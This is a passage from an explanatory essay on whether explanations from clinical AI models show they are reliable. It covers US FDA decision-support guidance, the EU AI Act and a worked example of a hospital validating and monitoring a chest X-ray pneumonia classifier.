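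How much a rationale supports a recommendation therefore depends on how well someone checks it. In an invented example, a model is right for 80% of patients, and its rationale reads well for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A well-written rationale then raises the probability that the recommendation is right only from 80% to 81%. If a doctor who checks the rationales approves 90% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, the doctor's approval raises the probability from 80% to 95%. Models do write detailed justifications for wrong answers, as the early experiments with biased questions showed.

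Checking also takes expertise. When Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to patients' questions, the physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated the models about equally.

Even a thorough check supports only the one recommendation the doctor checked. Repeating the check for many patients and counting the errors gives evidence about the model. If a doctor checks 50 randomly chosen recommendations against the right answers and finds no errors, the model's error rate for similar patients is probably below about 6%. This would be a small validation study, and its result would mean the same if the model had given no reasons.

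## What regulators and hospitals can take from explanations

Few doctors have time to run even a small validation study on every model they use, so they depend on regulators to set conditions for selling the software and on their hospital to choose it well. American and European rules call for information about how a model performs and, to some extent, about the reasons behind its outputs, and these two kinds of information support different claims.

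### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
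3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the law firm Covington (2026) concluded that the 6 January revision clarified some points but was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

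A chest X-ray classifier analyses an image, so it fails the first criterion and is a medical device whatever explanations come with it. A model that works from diagnoses and blood results can be exempt, so the fourth criterion matters much more for it.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the general method in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. A clinician can then judge whether the model is likely to be reliable for their own patients. The FDA also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. It says clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching their data to the criteria in a guideline. This comes closer to giving reasons for a single output and could help a clinician judge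 it. The recommendations don't mention heat maps or feature attributions, and a list of SHAP values without validation results would fall well short of them.

Clinicians also need time to review a recommendation. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because clinicians probably couldn't review its recommendations properly and automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a model that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same model predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight.

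The exemption relies on clinicians noticing when a recommendation they can review is wrong, but the experiments with clinicians only weakly support the assumption that they will. An exempt model could therefore reach patients without FDA review or an effective check by its users. This makes the validation results the most valuable part of what the FDA recommends, but developers don't have to follow its recommendations.

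### What the European AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include most AI medical devices, because device law already requires an outside body to assess them (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

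Until then, medical devices have to follow existing device law, which doesn't require explainable models. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, regulators mainly infer reliability from performance tests and documents about how developers built the system.

Article 13 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires systems to be transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that could change that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

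Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and overrule it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that are based on an AI system's output and significantly affect them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. A classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient whose pneumonia it missed has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

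Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the postponement didn't change. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then.

| Rule | What it asks for | Claim this could support |
|---|---|---|
| US fourth criterion | Validation results and a description of the data | The model is reliable for patients like those tested |
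| US fourth criterion | Relevant facts about this patient, including missing inputs | This output is right |
| Article 13 | Tested accuracy, including for particular groups | The model is reliable for patients like those tested |
| Article 13 | The system's ability to help explain its output, where applicable | This output is right, if the explanation is faithful |
| Article 14 | People who can monitor the system and notice anomalies | The model is still reliable |
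| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The hospital reached its decision in this way |

An explanation under Article 86 would be most useful to a patient who wanted to challenge the decision.

### Whether the Act requires post-hoc explanations

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, write, based on Article 14, that the Act requires clinical decision support systems either to be explainable by design or to use post-hoc methods. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reads the 2021 draft similarly. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) is more cautious, finding that the draft explicitly required only global explanations but arguing that people would generally need local ones to understand a particular output.

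*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out that the Act requires transparency, not explainability, and doesn't specify how much transparency is enough.

The final wording favours this second reading. Freyer and colleagues quote a version of Article 14 in which overseers interpret outputs taking into account "in particular" the available interpretation tools, but the final text has "for example". Article 13 requires a description of the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that not every system must have that ability. A radiologist can also interpret a score of 0.9 without a heat map, by learning what proportion of patients with that score turn out to have pneumonia.

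Regulators could decide that people need local explanations, such as heat maps, to oversee individual outputs properly. But a legal duty to supply these explanations wouldn't make them evidence of reliability. The EU AI Act deals with accuracy separately, in Article 15.

### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning think the dispute between supporters of accuracy and supporters of post-hoc explanations leaves out the people behind the system. They want clinicians to receive an *institutional explanation*, which covers who built the system and for what purpose, how clinicians took part, which patients the developers tested it on, and how the institution will audit and update it.

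Accuracy scores and heat maps have been compared to the consent form a patient signs before surgery. The comparison draws on Helen Nissenbaum's argument that the form is enough only because patients already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons. If patients didn't trust medicine, the form wouldn't change their minds. Similarly, an accuracy score or heat map should reassure a clinician only if there are already good grounds for trusting the institution that produced it.

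A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs, but many photographs taken in clinics were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. The accuracy score was correct, but nurses also needed to know what kind of photographs it applied to.

In another example, doctors urged a friend of one of the authors to have more chemotherapy because a model predicted that it would reduce the risk of the cancer returning. The doctors couldn't say how the developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. A list of the factors behind the prediction would have answered none of these questions.

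The argument is convincing for a score reported by the seller. PneuNet's 91% score is of little use to a hospital for adults, because the test used children's X-rays from a public dataset. The argument is less convincing for a hospital's own tests, since a hospital that tries a model on its own patients learns how often it is right, even if it doesn't trust the seller.

Institutional explanations can also be uninformative. A company with a poor model can truthfully write that it worked closely with clinicians, so the statement is weak evidence that the model is reliable. The names of the test hospitals, the dates and the number of missed cases are more useful because a buyer can check them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that clinicians can appraise how developers built and tested an opaque model much as they would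 appraise a treatment trial.

Theunissen and Browning probably overstate their case about the pneumonia patients with asthma. They argue that an explanation would only have identified asthma as the main factor and confused the doctors, whereas they would have learned from an institutional explanation that the predictions assumed each patient's usual care. But in Caruana's account, the doctors saw a readable rule about asthma before they worked out the role of intensive treatment. Developers can't describe a problem like this in an institutional explanation until somebody has noticed it.

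### Buying a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a European hospital for adults wants to buy a pneumonia classifier in 2027. The seller reports that it catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients, and demonstrates the classifier with heat maps centred on the lungs. Because the classifier will be on the market before August 2028, Article 13 may never apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The hospital can still use the contract to require everything Article 13 lists, along with notice of updates.

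If the seller can't say which adults it tested the classifier on, the hospital should probably stop there. Otherwise, the next step is local external validation. The hospital takes 2,000 of its own recent films, 200 of which show pneumonia according to radiologists who didn't see the classifier's output. These invented results are close to the seller's claims:

| | Portable films | Other films | All films |
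|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Caught | 112 (93%) | 64 (80%) | 176 (88%) |
| Patients without pneumonia | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 138 (23%) | 60 (5%) | 198 (11%) |

The overall result is direct evidence about the hospital's own patients, and it should raise the hospital's confidence considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cases caught is about 83% to 92%. A classifier with a true rate of only 75% would do this well less than once in 10,000 such tests. If the classifier had caught only 140 of the 200 cases, the interval would have been 63% to 76%, and no heat map could have compensated for that result.

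The subgroup results are more worrying. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. On films taken with other machines, the classifier misses one case in five, so the hospital should have less confidence in a negative result on those films. However, the confidence interval for the share of cases caught is wide, at 70% to 87%, and a hospital that examines twenty subgroups will probably find one that looks bad by chance. The hospital should therefore repeat the comparison on new films before drawing a firm conclusion.

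On portable films, the classifier catches more of the pneumonia but also raises many more false alarms. This would happen if it gave portable films higher scores regardless of what they showed. It could also happen if ward patients had more obvious pneumonia and more of the other conditions that look like it. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these causes.

### Looking for the shortcut

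Heat maps can help a hospital decide what to test. Suppose that several highlight the word "PORTABLE", which the X-ray machine prints in a corner. This is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the word, because heat maps of sound classifiers can highlight tags too. To test it, the hospital takes 200 ordinary films that the classifier has correctly cleared, pastes the word on each and runs the classifier again. It also pastes a blank label of the same size on copies of the films, to check whether any unusual mark changes the output.

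If the word turns 60 of the 200 outputs into alarms and the blank label turns only 3, the classifier is using the word. This finding should lower the hospital's confidence that the classifier will stay reliable, because a new machine might print a different label or none. It doesn't change the local validation results, which already include any errors the shortcut caused on those films.

If the word changes only 2 outputs, the true rate of such changes on similar films is probably below 4%, and the hospital can mostly stop worrying about the word. It still can't rule out effects from other differences between portable and ordinary films, such as contrast or the patient's posture. To check for these, it could compare the scores of patients who had both kinds of film on the same day, if there are enough of them. Finding no difference would raise confidence a little further, but the model could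 still be using a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on new patients without clinicians seeing its outputs. *TRIAGE* recommends such trials for detecting changes in the data without affecting care, and warns that tests on stored data can substantially overestimate reliability in use. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, hospitals still have no formal guidance on how to run silent trials.

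Suppose the trial covers 1,500 consecutive films, including 150 with pneumonia. The software can't process 15 of the 150, perhaps because they are blurred or arrive in the wrong format. It catches 119 of the other 135, or 88%, the same as before. But that is only 79% of all 150, and the hospital needs to plan for the films the software can't read. If the software had processed nearly all the films and still caught about 88%, the trial would have raised confidence directly by showing that the earlier result holds under everyday conditions.

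A silent trial can't show what happens when clinicians act on the outputs. The asthma model would have passed one, because patients with asthma would have continued to receive intensive care. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends following a silent trial by comparing how clinicians work with and without the AI, measuring changes in their decisions, the extra tests they order and their serious errors. The hospital could use the same comparison to test whether its radiologists do better with the heat maps switched on.

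### Monitoring after installation

Good results at installation can become out of date. Theunissen and Browning describe hospitals that adopted an algorithm early in the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which patients would deteriorate. The algorithm came from the software company Epic and had not been independently tested. They think using it was defensible when doctors had little else to go on, but not eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

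The number of alarms is the easiest thing to monitor, because counting them doesn't require knowing the right diagnoses. In the local validation, the classifier flagged 187 of every 1,000 films. Chance alone would rarely take this above about 215, so 250 alarms in the next 1,000 would be a reason to investigate. The cause could be a new scanner, or a flu outbreak, in which case the classifier may be working well.

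To measure accuracy, the hospital has to keep checking the classifier's outputs against diagnoses, but the radiologists' ordinary reports aren't a reliable source of those diagnoses. If a radiologist writes "pneumonia" because the classifier suggested it, the classifier will appear correct. Some radiologists therefore need to read a random sample of films without seeing the output. The sample should include films that the classifier cleared, which takes a lot of reading because, at the rates above, 200 of them would contain only about three missed cases.

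Falling accuracy in these samples is direct evidence that the classifier has become less reliable. If accuracy stays steady after a change of scanner, that is good evidence that the classifier works with the new scanner. A new version of the software needs a new local test.

The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the classifier. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, recommends explicitly deciding whether to expand, revise or stop, and allows for withdrawal based on monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor and retire their models.

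Explanations can save time when monitoring reveals a problem. If alarms rise after a new scanner arrives and the heat maps begin to highlight the edges of the films, the hospital has a specific suspicion to test. It can crop the edges from a few hundred films, run the model on them again and count how many of the extra alarms disappear.
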